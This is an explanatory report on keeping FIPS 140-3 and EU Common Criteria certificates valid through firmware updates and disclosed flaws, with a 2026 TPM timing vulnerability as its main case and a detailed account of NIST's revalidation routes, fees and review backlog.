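# Keeping hardware security certifications valid through firmware updates and newly found flaws

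## What a hardware security certificate covers and why a firmware update affects it

A hardware security certificate is an official statement that one named version of a product, usually a chip or a device built around one, passed a defined security evaluation. Governments set up the certification schemes, independent laboratories do the testing, and buyers rely on the result because they cannot take a chip apart and judge it themselves. Most security chips run firmware, which is software stored in the device to control its hardware directly. Manufacturers update this firmware after sale to add functions, correct faults and close security holes, but the certificate still refers to the version that was evaluated.

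In the summer of 2026 this problem reached customers who used Trusted Platform Modules (TPMs) from the European chipmaker STMicroelectronics. A TPM is a small security chip that holds a computer's secret keys and produces attestations, which are signed reports of the firmware and software the computer is running. *Applicability of security vulnerability TCG VRT0011 on STSAFE-TPM products* (2026), an STMicroelectronics advisory of 10 August, describes a flaw in ten of the company's TPM models. The time the chip takes to decrypt certain messages leaks information about their contents. An attacker who sends many requests and times the replies can work out the secret, in around two hours for a 2048-bit RSA key, and use it to forge attestations. The attack requires privileged access to the chip's command interface, according to the CERT Coordination Center's *TCG TPM 2.0 reference code found vulnerable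 to information leakage* (2026). STMicroelectronics had firmware fixes for two of the models, version 1.771 for one and 2.771 for the other, and offered only workarounds for the remaining eight.

Olivier Collart of STMicroelectronics wrote a security target, the document that sets out what evaluators will check, for firmware version 1.769, which has the flaw (Collart, 2022, *Trusted Platform Module ST33TPHF2X TPM Firmware 1.769 Security Target*). His target for the repaired firmware dates from May 2026 (Collart, 2026, *ST33TPHF2XSPI TPM Firmware 1.771 ST33TPHF2XI2C TPM Firmware 2.771 Security Target*). The certificate followed on 17 July, according to the public register of the EU's cybersecurity agency (ENISA, 2026, *ST33TPHF2XSPI & ST33TPHF2XI2C*). Until then, customers who install only certified firmware could not install the repair. Whether by planning or luck, the certificate came 24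 days before the advisory. When a flaw becomes public before the repair is certified, buyers have to either keep certified firmware that is unsafe or install the repair without a certificate.

*FIPS Validation and Updates, Patches, and CVEs* (2016), a notice from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) last revised in August 2026, explains that the original version keeps its validation (the US word for the grant of a certificate) but the patched version does not have one. NIST still strongly recommends patching first and seeking a new validation quickly afterwards. It leaves the decision to each organisation because the certification programme has neither the information nor the authority to make it. However, NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program*, the programme's main page, tells federal agencies to treat unvalidated cryptography as providing no protection,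 equivalent to plaintext. An agency that follows the advice to patch therefore becomes more secure, but its data officially counts as unencrypted until the patched version is validated.

### Who takes part and what each party produces

NIST and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security jointly run the US programme, the Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP). The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024) set up the EU scheme, the EUCC. Both have much the same roles under different names.

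| Party | US programme | EU scheme | What it produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Module vendor | Applicant, later certificate holder | The product, its documentation and, in the EU, a security target |
| Testing laboratory | CSTL | ITSEF | A report of tests and findings |
| Reviewer | CMVP | Certification body | The certificate; in the EU, also a public certification report |
| Buyer | Chiefly federal agencies | Any customer | A decision on whether the certified product suits its own risks |

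STMicroelectronics sponsored the evaluation of its chip, though the EU scheme bars vendors from assessing their own products. A French laboratory, Thales/CNES, completed the technical report on 24 June 2026, and the national cybersecurity agency ANSSI, acting as certification body, signed the certificate 23 days later. A certification body reviews the laboratory's results without repeating its work, checking that the report matches the evidence and that the laboratory applied the methods correctly.

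ANSSI's *Rapport de certification / Certification report EUCC-3090-2026-68* (2026) tells purchasers to read it with the security target and the user guides, because the result holds only for the evaluated version under the conditions of use those documents set out. A buyer who configures the chip differently is using a certified product in a way the evaluation did not cover.

### What FIPS 140-3 and Common Criteria test

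FIPS 140-3 is the US and Canadian standard for cryptographic modules, which are the hardware, firmware or software that encrypts data, makes signatures and holds keys. According to NIST's overview, it takes its requirements from the international standard ISO/IEC 19790 and its tests from another, ISO/IEC 24759. The laboratory works through a common list of requirements, checking among other things whether the module tests its own algorithms, where its random numbers come from, who may operate it, how keys enter and leave, and how it withstands physical interference. The standard has four levels, which SecureW2's vendor guide, *FIPS 140-3 Explained*, describes as running from basic software-only implementations at Level 1 to hardened modules with protection against environmental attacks at Level 4.

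Common Criteria (ISO/IEC 15408) applies to any kind of IT product, so it has no single list of requirements that every product must meet. Instead, the vendor states in a security target what the product is meant to protect and against whom. The security target may follow a protection profile, which is a shared set of requirements for a type of product such as TPMs. The evaluation assurance level (EAL) denotes a package of requirements for how thorough the evaluation must be. The AVA_VAN level, from 1 to 5, indicates how strong an attacker the evaluators considered. Under the EUCC, AVA_VAN levels 1 and 2 earn a certificate of "substantial" assurance, and levels 3 to 5 earn one of "high" assurance.

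The STMicroelectronics TPM passed at EAL4 with AVA_VAN level 5, the highest level on the scale of attacker strength. The result still depends on judgement. ANSSI reports that the analysis found departures from the cryptographic rules the agency applies. The laboratory took these into account in its search for vulnerabilities and found none that an attacker of the target strength could exploit. Other members of the international Common Criteria arrangement recognise this certificate only at EAL2, with an added requirement for repairing flaws.

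Both kinds of certificate apply only to what lies inside a certified boundary, which may be the whole product or part of it. FIPS 140-3 calls the certified part the cryptographic module, and Common Criteria calls it the target of evaluation. The EU regulation requires the certificate or the certification report to state unambiguously whether the boundary covers the entire product or only parts of it. In the US programme, the boundary can enclose one subsystem of a chip, and since February 2026 several such subsystems can share a certificate if they meet certain conditions, according to NIST's *FIPS 140-3 IG and RFG Announcements*. The vendor's choice of boundary determines which later updates matter. An update to code inside the boundary creates a new version of the certified part, while an update elsewhere leaves that part unchanged, although a FIPS certificate also names the operating environment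 in which the laboratory ran its tests.

This is why certificates carry version numbers. For example, NIST (2025) listed the SafeCase Security Module under certificate 5052 as hardware version 0x81001BD9 with firmware version 1.0.1. In the EU, vendors must promise that products they sell as certified are "strictly identical" to the one the laboratory evaluated. Buyers of the STMicroelectronics TPM can check that their chip matches by reading registers in its memory or calling a function that returns its identity. A single chip can have several certificates for different firmware versions. ANSSI certified another STMicroelectronics TPM with firmware 9.512 in March 2025 (ANSSI's *ST33KTPM2XSPI & ST33KTPM2X (TPM FIRMWARE 9.512)* (2025)) and separately with firmware 9.528 in July 2026 (ANSSI's *Rapport de certification / Certification report EUCC-3090-2026-64* (2026)).

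The timing flaw is a fair argument for such strictness, even when an update alters only a few lines. The whole weakness lay in how one decryption routine checked the padding of a message. A change of that size can introduce a flaw as easily as fix one, and a buyer cannot tell which from the version number alone.

### How a certificate loses its value

A certificate can become a poor guide to a product when the product changes, when someone finds a flaw in an unchanged product, or when the standard and the known methods of attack change.

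When a vendor changes the product, the certificate remains correct about the old version but does not cover the new one. The new firmware may well be better, but evidence of its security is missing. The vendor can often plan for this because it decides when to release an update and when to send it to a laboratory.

A newly found flaw comes without that notice. The certified version is still the one the laboratory tested, but the conclusion buyers drew from the test was wrong, or at least incomplete. Certification bodies and vendors warn of this in advance. ANSSI cautions in its report that certification does not guarantee a product free of exploitable vulnerabilities, and STMicroelectronics states in its advisory that no level of certification can rule out attacks that nobody has tested. These are legal disclaimers, but they accurately describe what testing can do. The TPM flaw also came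 from reference code published by the industry body behind the TPM standard, which no single evaluation was well placed to detect. The Trusted Computing Group's *TPM 2.0 RSA OAEP Timing Side-Channel Vulnerability* (2026) acknowledges the flaw in every revision up to 2025. Repairing such a flaw in firmware changes the product, so the vendor ends up with both problems.

A change of standard can restrict where a module may be used, even if nobody has changed or broken the module. NIST set 21 September 2026 as the last day on which agencies could choose modules validated under the previous standard, FIPS 140-2, for new systems. Under the programme's rules, those modules then move to its historical list, and agencies may use them only in existing systems. NIST makes smaller changes more often, and revised its guidance on FIPS 140-3 four times between February and November 2026. One of those revisions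 concerns the physical noise sources from which chips draw random numbers. Testing them under several operating conditions is strongly recommended until 31 December 2026 and required from 1 January 2027.

A chip that resisted every attack technique known to its evaluators may be broken by a better one a few years later. The EU regulation therefore gives national authorities the task of monitoring whether the assurance in a certificate still holds as threats evolve. Later sections cover the procedures for each of these events, which differ between the two schemes.

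### Expiry dates

Both schemes put an end date on every product certificate. The CMVP keeps a FIPS 140-3 module on its active list for five years, or for two if the module received an interim validation, which the programme introduced in 2024 to get through its queue faster. For example, sec-certs' *FIPS 140 Processing updates*, which tracks changes to the official listings, shows a Google encryption module validated on 30 October 2026 with an end date of 29 October 2031. The EUCC also limits certificates to five years, which a certification body may exceed only with prior approval from the national authority. The certificate for the repaired STMicroelectronics firmware runs to 16 July 2031.

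Firmware can change well before a five-year certificate expires. ANSSI certified version 9.528 of the other STMicroelectronics TPM sixteen months after version 9.512, whose certificate runs until March 2030. An unexpired certificate is therefore weak evidence about a chip in service. The buyer also has to know which firmware the chip is running and whether anyone has found a flaw in it since the laboratory finished its evaluation.

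### Why certification matters for AI chips

Governance features are functions in an AI chip that let an outside party verify or limit its use, such as a location check, a usage limit or a licence that the owner must renew to keep the chip running. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposes such features to enforce export controls and, later, international agreements on AI. The likely attacker is the chip's own owner, who has the hardware in hand and plenty of time, and CNAS warns that commercial versions are not typically built to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access. A government that relies on these features has good reason to want an independent laboratory's findings as well as the manufacturer's word. AI chips already go through certification for their cryptography. Nvidia's H100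 holds a FIPS 140-3 certificate at Level 2, according to *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU*, an announcement by Corsec, the consultancy that assisted Nvidia. That certification does not test whether a location check can be fooled. CNAS's proposed design would also block any chip whose firmware is out of date, forcing owners to install security patches. This is a sensible way to deal with known flaws, but if the certificate names only the old firmware, each compulsory patch would leave every working chip running uncertified firmware.

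## How the US programme recertifies a changed cryptographic module

The CMVP uses the term revalidation for bringing a changed version of a module under a certificate. The work depends on what the vendor changed, and NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Cryptographic Module Validation Program Management Manual* (2025) sets out twelve routes, from correcting a contact address to testing an entirely new module. If a change fits none of the lighter routes, the CMVP treats the product as a new module and requires full validation.

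These rules come from version 2.4 of the manual, dated May 2025, which NIST has since archived. The manual's structure appears unchanged, since the section numbers in two more recent NIST documents match version 2.4. NIST's notice on patching, revised in August 2026, cites section 7.1.11 for vulnerability fixes, and NIST's *Modules In Process List* (2026), updated on 30 November, cites section 4.3.4 for submissions on hold. Individual rules may have changed, however, and the notice describes the route for vulnerability fixes more broadly than version 2.4 does.

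Vendors have to submit every revalidation to the CMVP through a testing laboratory, even when they are only correcting an address. The vendor first reviews its change against all the requirements of the standard. The laboratory then makes its own assessment and runs any tests the change requires.

The lighter routes are possible because the standard consists of many small statements, called assertions, each with its own tests. When firmware changes, the laboratory reviews the complete list, identifies the assertions that the change affects and any that newly apply, and runs the tests for those. It relies on the earlier test report for the rest. For most code changes, a vendor that moves to a different laboratory must therefore hand over that report, along with the source code of both the certified and the changed version. The new laboratory must confirm that the first set of code is the certified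 version and that the vendor has made no other changes, including unintended ones.

### The four main routes for changed firmware

Four of the CMVP's twelve routes matter most for firmware updates: non-security-relevant change (NSRL), common vulnerabilities and exposures (CVE), update (UPDT) and full submission (FS).

| Route | Permitted changes | Tests | Certificate | Expiry date | Must it meet the latest guidance? |
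|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSRL | Changes that affect no security requirement | Affected assertions, normally including the version number | Same number, updated | Unchanged | No |
| CVE | The fix for a catalogued vulnerability and whatever it directly forces | Affected assertions and a reduced regression set; algorithms again if the fix requires it | Same number, updated | Unchanged | No, except on managing CVEs |
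| UPDT | Security changes below 30% in each of five areas | Affected assertions and the full regression set | New number | New: five years, or two for an interim validation | Yes |
| FS | Any, since the module counts as new | Full testing | New number | New: five years, or two for an interim validation | Yes |

Regression tests repeat earlier tests to check that a change has not broken something else. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Resources* sets the minimum tests for each route, and the laboratory may have to add more.

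NSRL depends on what counts as "security-relevant", and NIST gives no complete list. The laboratory has to judge whether a change affects the standard's security objectives or the detailed requirements that follow from them. It works from design documents and comparisons of the old and new source code, and can ask the CMVP to confirm its judgement before submitting.

Under NSRL, the laboratory may not have to test every model that a certificate covers. In NIST's example, two hardware models share one firmware component, and each also has components of its own. If the vendor changes only the shared component and it compiles to the same binary for both models, the laboratory can test either one. If the binaries differ, the laboratory has to test both. The CMVP removes from the certificate any version or configuration that the laboratory did not retest, unless the laboratory explains why no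 retest was necessary.

UPDT is for changes that affect security but leave most of the module as it was. Its main drawback is that the whole module has to meet the guidance in force on the day of submission. For example, NIST issued new guidance on random number generation and environmental testing on 20 November 2026. A vendor that submits a UPDT now has to meet whatever parts apply to its module, even if the update concerns neither subject. If the module's certificate still rests on an older assessment of its source of randomness, that source also needs a separate certificate. A UPDT gives the module's certificate a new expiry date, and vendors can also use it to renew the certificate of a module they have not changed.

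A vendor needs a full submission for every new module, for changes too large for UPDT, and to claim a higher security level in any section of the standard. A vendor that lowers a level can use UPDT.

The other eight routes have narrower purposes:

- Vendor Update (VUP) corrects administrative details.
- Vendor Affirmed Operational Environment (VAOE) changes the list of environments that the vendor vouches for without laboratory tests.
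- Algorithm Update (ALG) adds test results for an algorithm already in the module.
- Operational Environment Update (OEUP) changes the list of tested environments.
- Rebrand (RBND) lets another company sell the module under its own name.
- Port Sub Chip (PTSC) moves a certified subsystem into a different chip.
- Algorithm Transition (TRNS) deals with algorithms that NIST is phasing out.
- Physical Enclosure (PHYS) covers a new casing.

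A vendor cannot use any of these eight to include an ordinary bug fix. For new environments, rebranding and transfers to another chip, NIST explicitly rules out unrelated fixes, even harmless ones.

The CMVP also requires any revalidation to start from a completed validation. A vendor whose first patch is still in the queue cannot submit a second revalidation that builds on it, although the programme allows some changes to a pending submission. For firmware that changes every few weeks, this rule may matter more than the amount of testing, because each certified version has to wait for the one before it.

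### The 30% rule

A module qualifies for UPDT if the vendor has changed less than 30% of its security features. The laboratory does not work out one overall percentage. It calculates a separate ratio for each of five areas, dividing the number of changed items by the total number in that area:

- algorithms that the programme approves or allows
- sensitive security parameters, such as keys and passwords
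- approved security services, which are operations that the module performs on request
- self-tests
- security states, which are conditions such as "locked" or "error" in the vendor's formal model of how the module behaves

None of the five ratios may exceed 30%. In NIST's example, a vendor that changes two services out of ten has a ratio of 20%. The table applies the rule to two releases of an invented module.

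| Area | Total items | Changed in release A | Ratio for A | Changed in release B | Ratio for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | 10 | 2 | 20% | 0 | 0% |
| Sensitive parameters | 40 | 6 | 15% | 2 | 5% |
| Services | 10 | 2 | 20% | 4 | 40% |
| Self-tests | 12 | 3 | 25% | 0 | 0% |
| Security states | 8 | 1 | 12.5% | 0 | 0% |

Release A changes 14 of the module's 80 items and qualifies for UPDT, because its highest ratio is 25%. Release B changes only 6 items, or 7.5% of the total, but 4 of them are services. That puts the ratio for services at 40%, so the vendor must make a full submission.

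The ratio is a crude measure of risk. It counts items, so a one-line correction to an algorithm appears to weigh as much as a complete rewrite. Vendors of small modules also reach the limit sooner than vendors of large ones. If a module has only three services, a change to any one of them produces a ratio of 33%. This puts small designs at a disadvantage, although security engineers generally prefer them because less can go wrong.

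NIST's wording is unclear about whether a change of exactly 30% qualifies. One sentence requires changes of less than 30%, while another forbids only ratios above 30%. A vendor that has changed three services out of ten would be wise to have its laboratory ask the CMVP before submitting. The laboratory has to justify its figures in any case, and the CMVP can reject them and require a full submission.

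### The route for vulnerability fixes

Until 2018, FIPS 140 had no special process for fixing vulnerabilities, although Common Criteria and the payment card industry's rules did. *Reconciling Vulnerability Responses Within FIPS 140 Security Certifications* (Deboyser, 2018) recounts how this changed. Fabien Deboyser, a certification engineer at Thales, which sells FIPS-certified products, raised the problem at an industry conference in 2016. The Cryptographic Module User Forum, an industry group, then set up a working group with Deboyser as chair. Its active members came from NIST, Thales and four other companies, mostly testing laboratories.

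The group wanted to let vendors revalidate a fix without the full process for security-relevant updates. It first planned to cover all publicly known vulnerabilities, but agreed to start with those in the CVE database, a public catalogue that gives each vulnerability its own identifier. The group submitted its proposal after two years of work, and NIST added the new route to its FIPS 140-2 guidance in May 2018. According to Deboyser, vendors paid no certification fee and did not have to meet guidance issued since the original validation, but revalidation did not extend the certificate's expiry date.

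NIST kept most of this arrangement for FIPS 140-3. The laboratory examines each modification, tests the affected assertions and runs the reduced regression set. If the fix changes how an algorithm works, that algorithm may also need retesting under a separate NIST programme that compares its output with known correct answers. The certificate keeps its number and expiry date. If the vendor can fix a catalogued vulnerability without a security-relevant change, it can use the NSRL route instead.

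The CVE route has two drawbacks, one for vendors and one for their customers. For vendors, the release may contain only the fix and the changes it directly requires, such as a new version number and a change to the service that reports it. A release that also contains a new feature or an unrelated bug fix does not qualify. Without this restriction, vendors could keep adding features under old rules, because the CVE route exempts them from most newer guidance. However, a vendor that normally combines its fixes into periodic releases has to prepare a separate release, made up of the certified code plus the security fix.

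Customers face a different problem, because the CMVP normally removes the old version from the certificate once it has validated the fix. NIST describes the old version as "in essence, Revoked". Suppose an organisation has 10,000 devices and has installed the fix on 6,000 of them by the day the CMVP updates the certificate. Those 6,000 were running uncertified firmware until that day, and the other 4,000 are uncertified from then on. To keep the whole fleet certified throughout, the organisation would have to switch every device that same day, which would leave them all vulnerable until then.

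It makes sense to stop certifying firmware with a known flaw, and the rule gives slow organisations a reason to update sooner. But a hospital or data centre may be slow because it tests each update before installing it, and it does not control when the certificate changes. NIST lets the old version stay on the certificate if the vendor can show that operating rules in the module's security policy, the public document on how to use it, are enough to prevent the attack.

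Version 2.4 of the manual limits the fast route to vulnerabilities with a CVE entry. In its August 2026 notice, NIST says the route also covers "a security relevant maintenance/bug fix". This may reflect a newer rule or just loose wording, since the notice cites the same section of the manual. Under the narrower rule, a vendor that finds a flaw before anyone else would need a CVE entry to use the fast route, and publishing that entry would alert attackers to the flaw.

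### Classifying three firmware releases

Three further releases for the same invented module show how these rules work together. The certificate is active and covers firmware 2.0.

Version 2.0.1 fixes a driver that sometimes loses temperature sensor readings. The laboratory first confirms that the driver is inside the certified boundary, then checks how the module uses the readings. If the module uses them only to set the fan speed, the fix affects no security requirement and qualifies for NSRL. The laboratory compares the source code, checks the list of assertions, and tests at least that the module reports its new version number correctly. The CMVP then adds 2.0.1 to the existing certificate, and 2.0 can stay on it.

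The same repair would be security-relevant if the module erased its keys when it overheated, because the sensor would be part of its protection against attack. Without a CVE entry, the vendor would have to use UPDT, unless the CMVP accepted the broader reading of the CVE route. NIST takes a similar approach when a vendor wants to list several hardware models on one certificate. If two models have similar network ports but different firmware drivers, the difference counts as security-relevant when source code analysis shows that it introduces vulnerabilities.

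Version 2.0.2 fixes a flaw in how the module checks digital signatures that lets an attacker get a forged signature accepted. The flaw has a CVE entry. Signature checking is one of the module's approved functions, so the change is security-relevant and NSRL is not available. The laboratory confirms that the release contains only the fix and its direct consequences, then tests the affected assertions and runs the CVE regression set. The signature algorithm probably has to be retested too, because the fix changes its code. When the CMVP approves the result, it adds 2.0.2 to the certificate and removes 2.0 and 2.0.1, which both contain the flaw.

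The contents and timing of 2.0.2 also depend on whether the CMVP has validated 2.0.1, which contains the driver fix. If it has, the vendor can build 2.0.2 on 2.0.1. If 2.0.1 is still waiting for approval, the latest validated version is 2.0. The vendor then has to either leave the driver fix out of 2.0.2, because it would count as an unrelated change, or delay the security fix until 2.0.1 is validated.

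Version 2.1 combines the signature fix with two driver fixes and a new feature that produces signed reports of how much the device has been used. The feature adds one service and two keys. The signature fix on its own would qualify for the CVE route and the driver fixes for NSRL, but the new feature rules out both for the combined release. The laboratory therefore calculates the five ratios, in this case counting new items as changes against the old totals:

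- Algorithms: 1 of 10, or 10%.
- Sensitive parameters: 2 of 40, or 5%.
- Services: the new one and the existing signature service, so 2 of 10, or 20%.
- Self-tests: 1 of 12, or about 8%.
- Security states: none of 8, or 0%.

All five ratios are below 30%, so the release qualifies for UPDT. The module must pass the full regression set and meet all current guidance. The CMVP then issues a certificate with a new number and a new expiry date. If the feature had added three services, the services ratio would have been 40% and the vendor would have needed a full submission.

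A vendor in this position would do better to submit 2.0.2 first, and 2.1 once the CMVP has finished with 2.0.2. The vendor would have to pay a laboratory twice and maintain two sets of firmware for a time, but it could get the urgent fix certified without waiting for the work on the new feature or the larger submission.

### How the CMVP handles reported flaws

The CMVP can act on a flaw before the vendor submits a fix. It may learn of the flaw from the vendor, the laboratory or a CVE entry in the US National Vulnerability Database. NIST and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security then investigate with the laboratory whether the flaw undermines the validation. The two agencies can revoke the validation, add a caveat to the module's public listing, or take no action. They may also notify the body that accredits the laboratories, in case the laboratory did poor work.

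Vendors must keep track of CVEs that affect their modules, under section 11.A of the programme's Implementation Guidance. This section is the only general guidance that vendors must still follow on the CVE route, which exempts them from other guidance issued since the original submission. NIST's log of revisions from July 2023 to November 2026 shows no change to it.

A vendor or laboratory that discovers a problem with a validation must tell the CMVP and propose a date for submitting a correction. The CMVP then considers how serious the problem is, how soon the correction will arrive and whether the vendor came forward voluntarily. It may leave the module on the active list until the revalidation is complete. This encourages vendors to report problems early, but an active certificate can therefore cover firmware with a flaw that the CMVP already knows about. If the correction does not arrive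 "in a timely manner", the CMVP may move the module to the historical or revoked list.

An agency may keep using a module with historical status if it judges the risk acceptable. A module usually becomes historical because its certificate has expired, NIST has stopped approving one of its algorithms, or it contains another module that has become historical. Newly found flaws are not the usual reason. Dependence on a contained module can catch a vendor by surprise, because the status of its product then depends on another company's certificate.

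Revocation is more serious because the validation is no longer valid and nobody may cite the certificate as evidence of compliance. NIST gives four examples of what can lead to it: a security flaw, typically one that requires a code change; false information in the original submission; a vulnerable version that a CVE fix has replaced; and documentation errors that could affect the user's security. A vendor can therefore lose its certificate over a documentation error even if the firmware works as intended.

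The vendor of a historical module can still use the CVE route to fix a vulnerability, but cannot use NSRL to fix an ordinary bug. The CVE route doesn't change the expiry date, so it cannot renew an expired certificate. UPDT can, because it produces a new certificate with a new expiry date.

Other agencies base their own rules on these categories, and the terms do not always match. The US Election Assistance Commission (EAC, 2026), which runs a certification programme for voting systems, requires "current" FIPS modules. It issued a formal interpretation of "current" in June 2026 because neither NIST nor the EAC's own guidelines defined the word.

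Modules certified under the older FIPS 140-2 standard are harder to recertify. Jason Lawlor of the testing company Lightship Security reported in an October 2025 conference presentation that laboratories could no longer submit revalidations under that standard (Lawlor, 2025). NIST's notice on patching still mentions the old standard's route for CVE fixes. If Lawlor is right, vendors can no longer use that route and would need a full submission under FIPS 140-3 to certify repaired firmware, even if they had changed only a few lines of code.

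## How long US certification takes and what became of the backlog

A vendor that wants a new FIPS 140-3 certificate pays a laboratory to test its module, then waits for the CMVP to review the laboratory's report. In May 2024 the CMVP's part took about two years. By November 2026 most modules waited no more than a month for a reviewer to start work. The whole process still takes much longer, because laboratory testing comes before that wait and rounds of questions come after it. A realistic estimate for a module that enters a laboratory in late 2026 is five months to a year. Security fixes on the CVE route go through a separate queue, and there are no public figures on how long that takes.

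### The stages and who controls them

The CMVP publishes two lists of unfinished work, one for modules still in a laboratory and one, called Modules In Process, for those it has received. The CMVP had 181 modules on 26 November 2026, eight of them listed without names (NIST, 2026), and laboratories had 226 on 28 November (NIST, 2026). The table shows the modules by stage, as defined in *Modules In Process*, NIST's page explaining the list.

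| Stage | Who has to act | What happens | Modules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implementation under test | Laboratory and vendor | The laboratory tests the module and writes its report | 226 |
| Cost recovery | Laboratory and NIST's billing office | NIST collects its fee | 3 |
| Pending resubmission | Laboratory | The laboratory answers comments from a quick first check | 13 |
| Pending review | CMVP | The report waits until reviewers are free | 13 |
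| Review | CMVP | Reviewers read the report and compile their comments | 69 |
| Comment resolution (laboratory) | Laboratory | The laboratory answers the comments and does more tests if necessary | 51 |
| Comment resolution (CMVP) | CMVP | Reviewers check the answers | 20 |
| Finalization | Both | After a last check, the CMVP assigns a certificate number | 4 |

Of the 173 named modules, 102 were awaiting action by the CMVP and 64 by the laboratories, so hiring more reviewers would shorten only some of the delays. One Cisco router module had been back with its laboratory since January.

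Testing a module at Level 1 takes two to four months, according to *Navigating the FIPS 140-3 Process* (Lawlor, 2025). Hardware at higher levels also needs physical tests, so the vendor may have to ship devices to the laboratory or host laboratory staff. NIST's list of modules in testing is little help in checking these figures, because vendors choose whether to appear on it and NIST describes it as a marketing service. About 30 of the 226 modules listed had been there since 2024, but some of those projects may have stalled for commercial reasons.

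A vendor can also finish the main tests and still be unable to submit, because the CMVP first requires separate certificates for the module's algorithms and for its entropy source, the component that supplies randomness. In February 2026, the software company Geomys had completed the algorithm and functional tests for version 1.26.0 of the Go programming language's cryptographic module, but NIST had sent back comments on the entropy source. That version was already shipping to users. Geomys' *Go and FIPS 140 February update* (2026) explains that the laboratory had not requested data that NIST's new test procedures might require, and those procedures did not appear to be public. The module was on the CMVP's list by early May, according to Geomys' *Go and FIPS 140 May update* (2026). At that point, the only version with a certificate was 1.0.0, which first appeared in Go 1.24, two releases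 earlier.

### What certification costs

NIST charges from $16,000 to review a full submission at Level 1 to $19,000 at Level 4, according to its fee schedule, updated in January (NIST, 2026). A UPDT submission, the route for larger security changes, costs $5,500, and a CVE or NSRL submission costs $2,500. NIST can add $1,000 to $4,000 if a complex or badly prepared report takes extra time to review. The Level 1 fee has doubled since 2019. NIST charged nothing for CVE submissions at first, but by 2024 it charged $2,000 under FIPS 140-3.

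Vendors pay much more to laboratories and consultants than to NIST. NIST's *Information on CST Lab Accreditation and Fees* (2016) refers vendors to each laboratory for its prices. *The State of PQC Support from HSM OEMs*, a report on hardware security modules by the analyst firm ABI Research, estimates the total at $200,000 or more, which would make NIST's fee less than a tenth of the bill. The report also puts the queue for review at nearly two years, but this was no longer true by 2026.

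The fees may still affect how a vendor schedules its patches. Four separate CVE submissions in a year cost $10,000 in NIST fees, almost twice the fee for one UPDT, and laboratory work is extra. This gives vendors a reason to save up fixes, although the rules of the CVE route favour releasing each one separately.

### How the backlog grew

The CMVP began reviewing FIPS 140-3 modules in 2022, while it still had many reports to process under the older FIPS 140-2. It had accepted new FIPS 140-2 modules until the end of March that year. According to Corsec's *Resolution on the CMVP’s FIPS 140 Queue*, only 19 modules had completed validation under the new standard by spring 2024. Based on data from an automated monitoring project, the paper reports that the government's part of a FIPS 140-3 validation took 647 days in October 2023 and 728 days in May 2024. The figure for FIPS 140-2 modules stayed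 close to 400 days.

NIST attributes the delays to a growing number of modules, their increasing complexity and faster software releases. Celi, Calis and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in a draft NIST guide, *Automation of the NIST Cryptographic Module Validation Program*, that vendors, laboratories and the programme could not keep up. Lawlor estimated the CMVP's staff at about 15 people in 2025 and said the programme was growing while its resources shrank.

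The research project sec-certs saves daily copies of the CMVP's list, and sec-certs' *FIPS 140 Modules In Process* records how many modules were on it. The table combines those totals with figures from Lawlor and NIST.

| Date | Modules on the list | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 25 February 2023 | 309 | sec-certs |
| 29 October 2023 | 201 | sec-certs |
| 13 September 2024 | 238 | sec-certs |
| 19 November 2024 | 173 | sec-certs |
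| 29 January 2025 | 176 | sec-certs |
| 24 September 2025 | 236 | Lawlor |
| 24 July 2026 | 244 | sec-certs |
| 22 August 2026 | 196 | sec-certs |
| 21 September 2026 | 202 | sec-certs |
| 9 November 2026 | 203 | sec-certs |
| 26 November 2026 | 181 | NIST |

The length of the list is a poor guide to the wait, and the histories of individual modules are better evidence. In October 2023 the list held 201 modules, almost the same number as in September 2026, yet a FIPS 140-3 validation took 647 days at that time. When reviewers work faster, modules move from waiting to review and then to comments, but they stay on the list until the CMVP issues a certificate.

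### Interim validations and their expiry

In February 2024 the CMVP proposed to clear the queue by granting certificates after a shorter review. Under its first plan, these "provisional" certificates would have lasted one year. The CMVP also wanted nearly all the vendors to convert their reports to a new structured format, which had not yet led to any certificates. After several weeks of meetings with vendors and laboratories, it dropped the conversion requirement and settled on voluntary "interim validations" that lasted two years. Only modules submitted before January 2024 qualified.

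In June 2024 the CMVP started on the reports whose vendors had accepted a shorter review, and put them ahead of other waiting reports. A vendor that insisted on a full review therefore had to wait until the CMVP had dealt with these. In *Final Call to Submit for Interim Validation* (2024), the testing laboratory atsec describes the resulting certificates as offering reduced assurance because the CMVP reviewed the modules less rigorously.

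The list shrank from 238 modules in September 2024 to 173 in November, and atsec considered the queue much improved. A year later, Lawlor concluded that the measures had not significantly shortened the process. Both assessments are plausible, because interim validation directly helped only modules from before 2024. One later module, for Rocky Linux encryption, was waiting for review on 2 February 2025 and still waiting nine months later, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry*. It received its certificate on 23 June 2026, according to atsec's *Cryptographic Testing*, more than 16 months after it first appeared.

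The first interim certificates expired in June 2026. To replace one with a five-year certificate, a vendor could submit a UPDT, which required paying another fee and rejoining the main queue. Interim validation had therefore postponed some of the CMVP's work to 2026, when vendors were also trying to replace their FIPS 140-2 modules.

NIST's list does not mark renewals, so it is impossible to count how many vendors returned to renew, though there are hints that some did. According to sec-certs, a Motorola encryption engine joined the list in December 2022 and was close to validation in November 2024. An interim certificate from that time would have expired in late 2026, and a module with the same name went into review on 11 September 2026, but it could equally be a new version. The CMVP kept up with any renewals, since its list shrank by 63 modules between late July and late November.

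### Lighter reviews and automation

On 24 September 2025 the CMVP had 236 modules on its list, and it issued only seven validations in August and September. Lawlor reports that around 1 October the CMVP told laboratories it would give some modules, such as Level 1 software, "focused reviews". It forecast a six-month queue by the end of 2025 and no queue by mid-2026. A partial government shutdown complicated the start. Reviewers counted as essential and kept working, but billing staff did not, and a submission cannot proceed until NIST's billing office receives payment.

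The forecasts were roughly right. Two modules that joined the list in May and June 2025, one from Amazon and one from Intel, were still waiting at the end of the year, after about seven months. A DigiCert module that appeared in March 2026 waited 36 days. Output also rose. The laboratory atsec alone lists at least six certificates dated between 17 and 25 June 2026.

Lighter reviews probably account for much of the CMVP's speedup, given the timing, although NIST has not published a breakdown. Certificates from this period may therefore depend more than earlier ones on the work of the laboratory, which is a company that the vendor chooses and pays.

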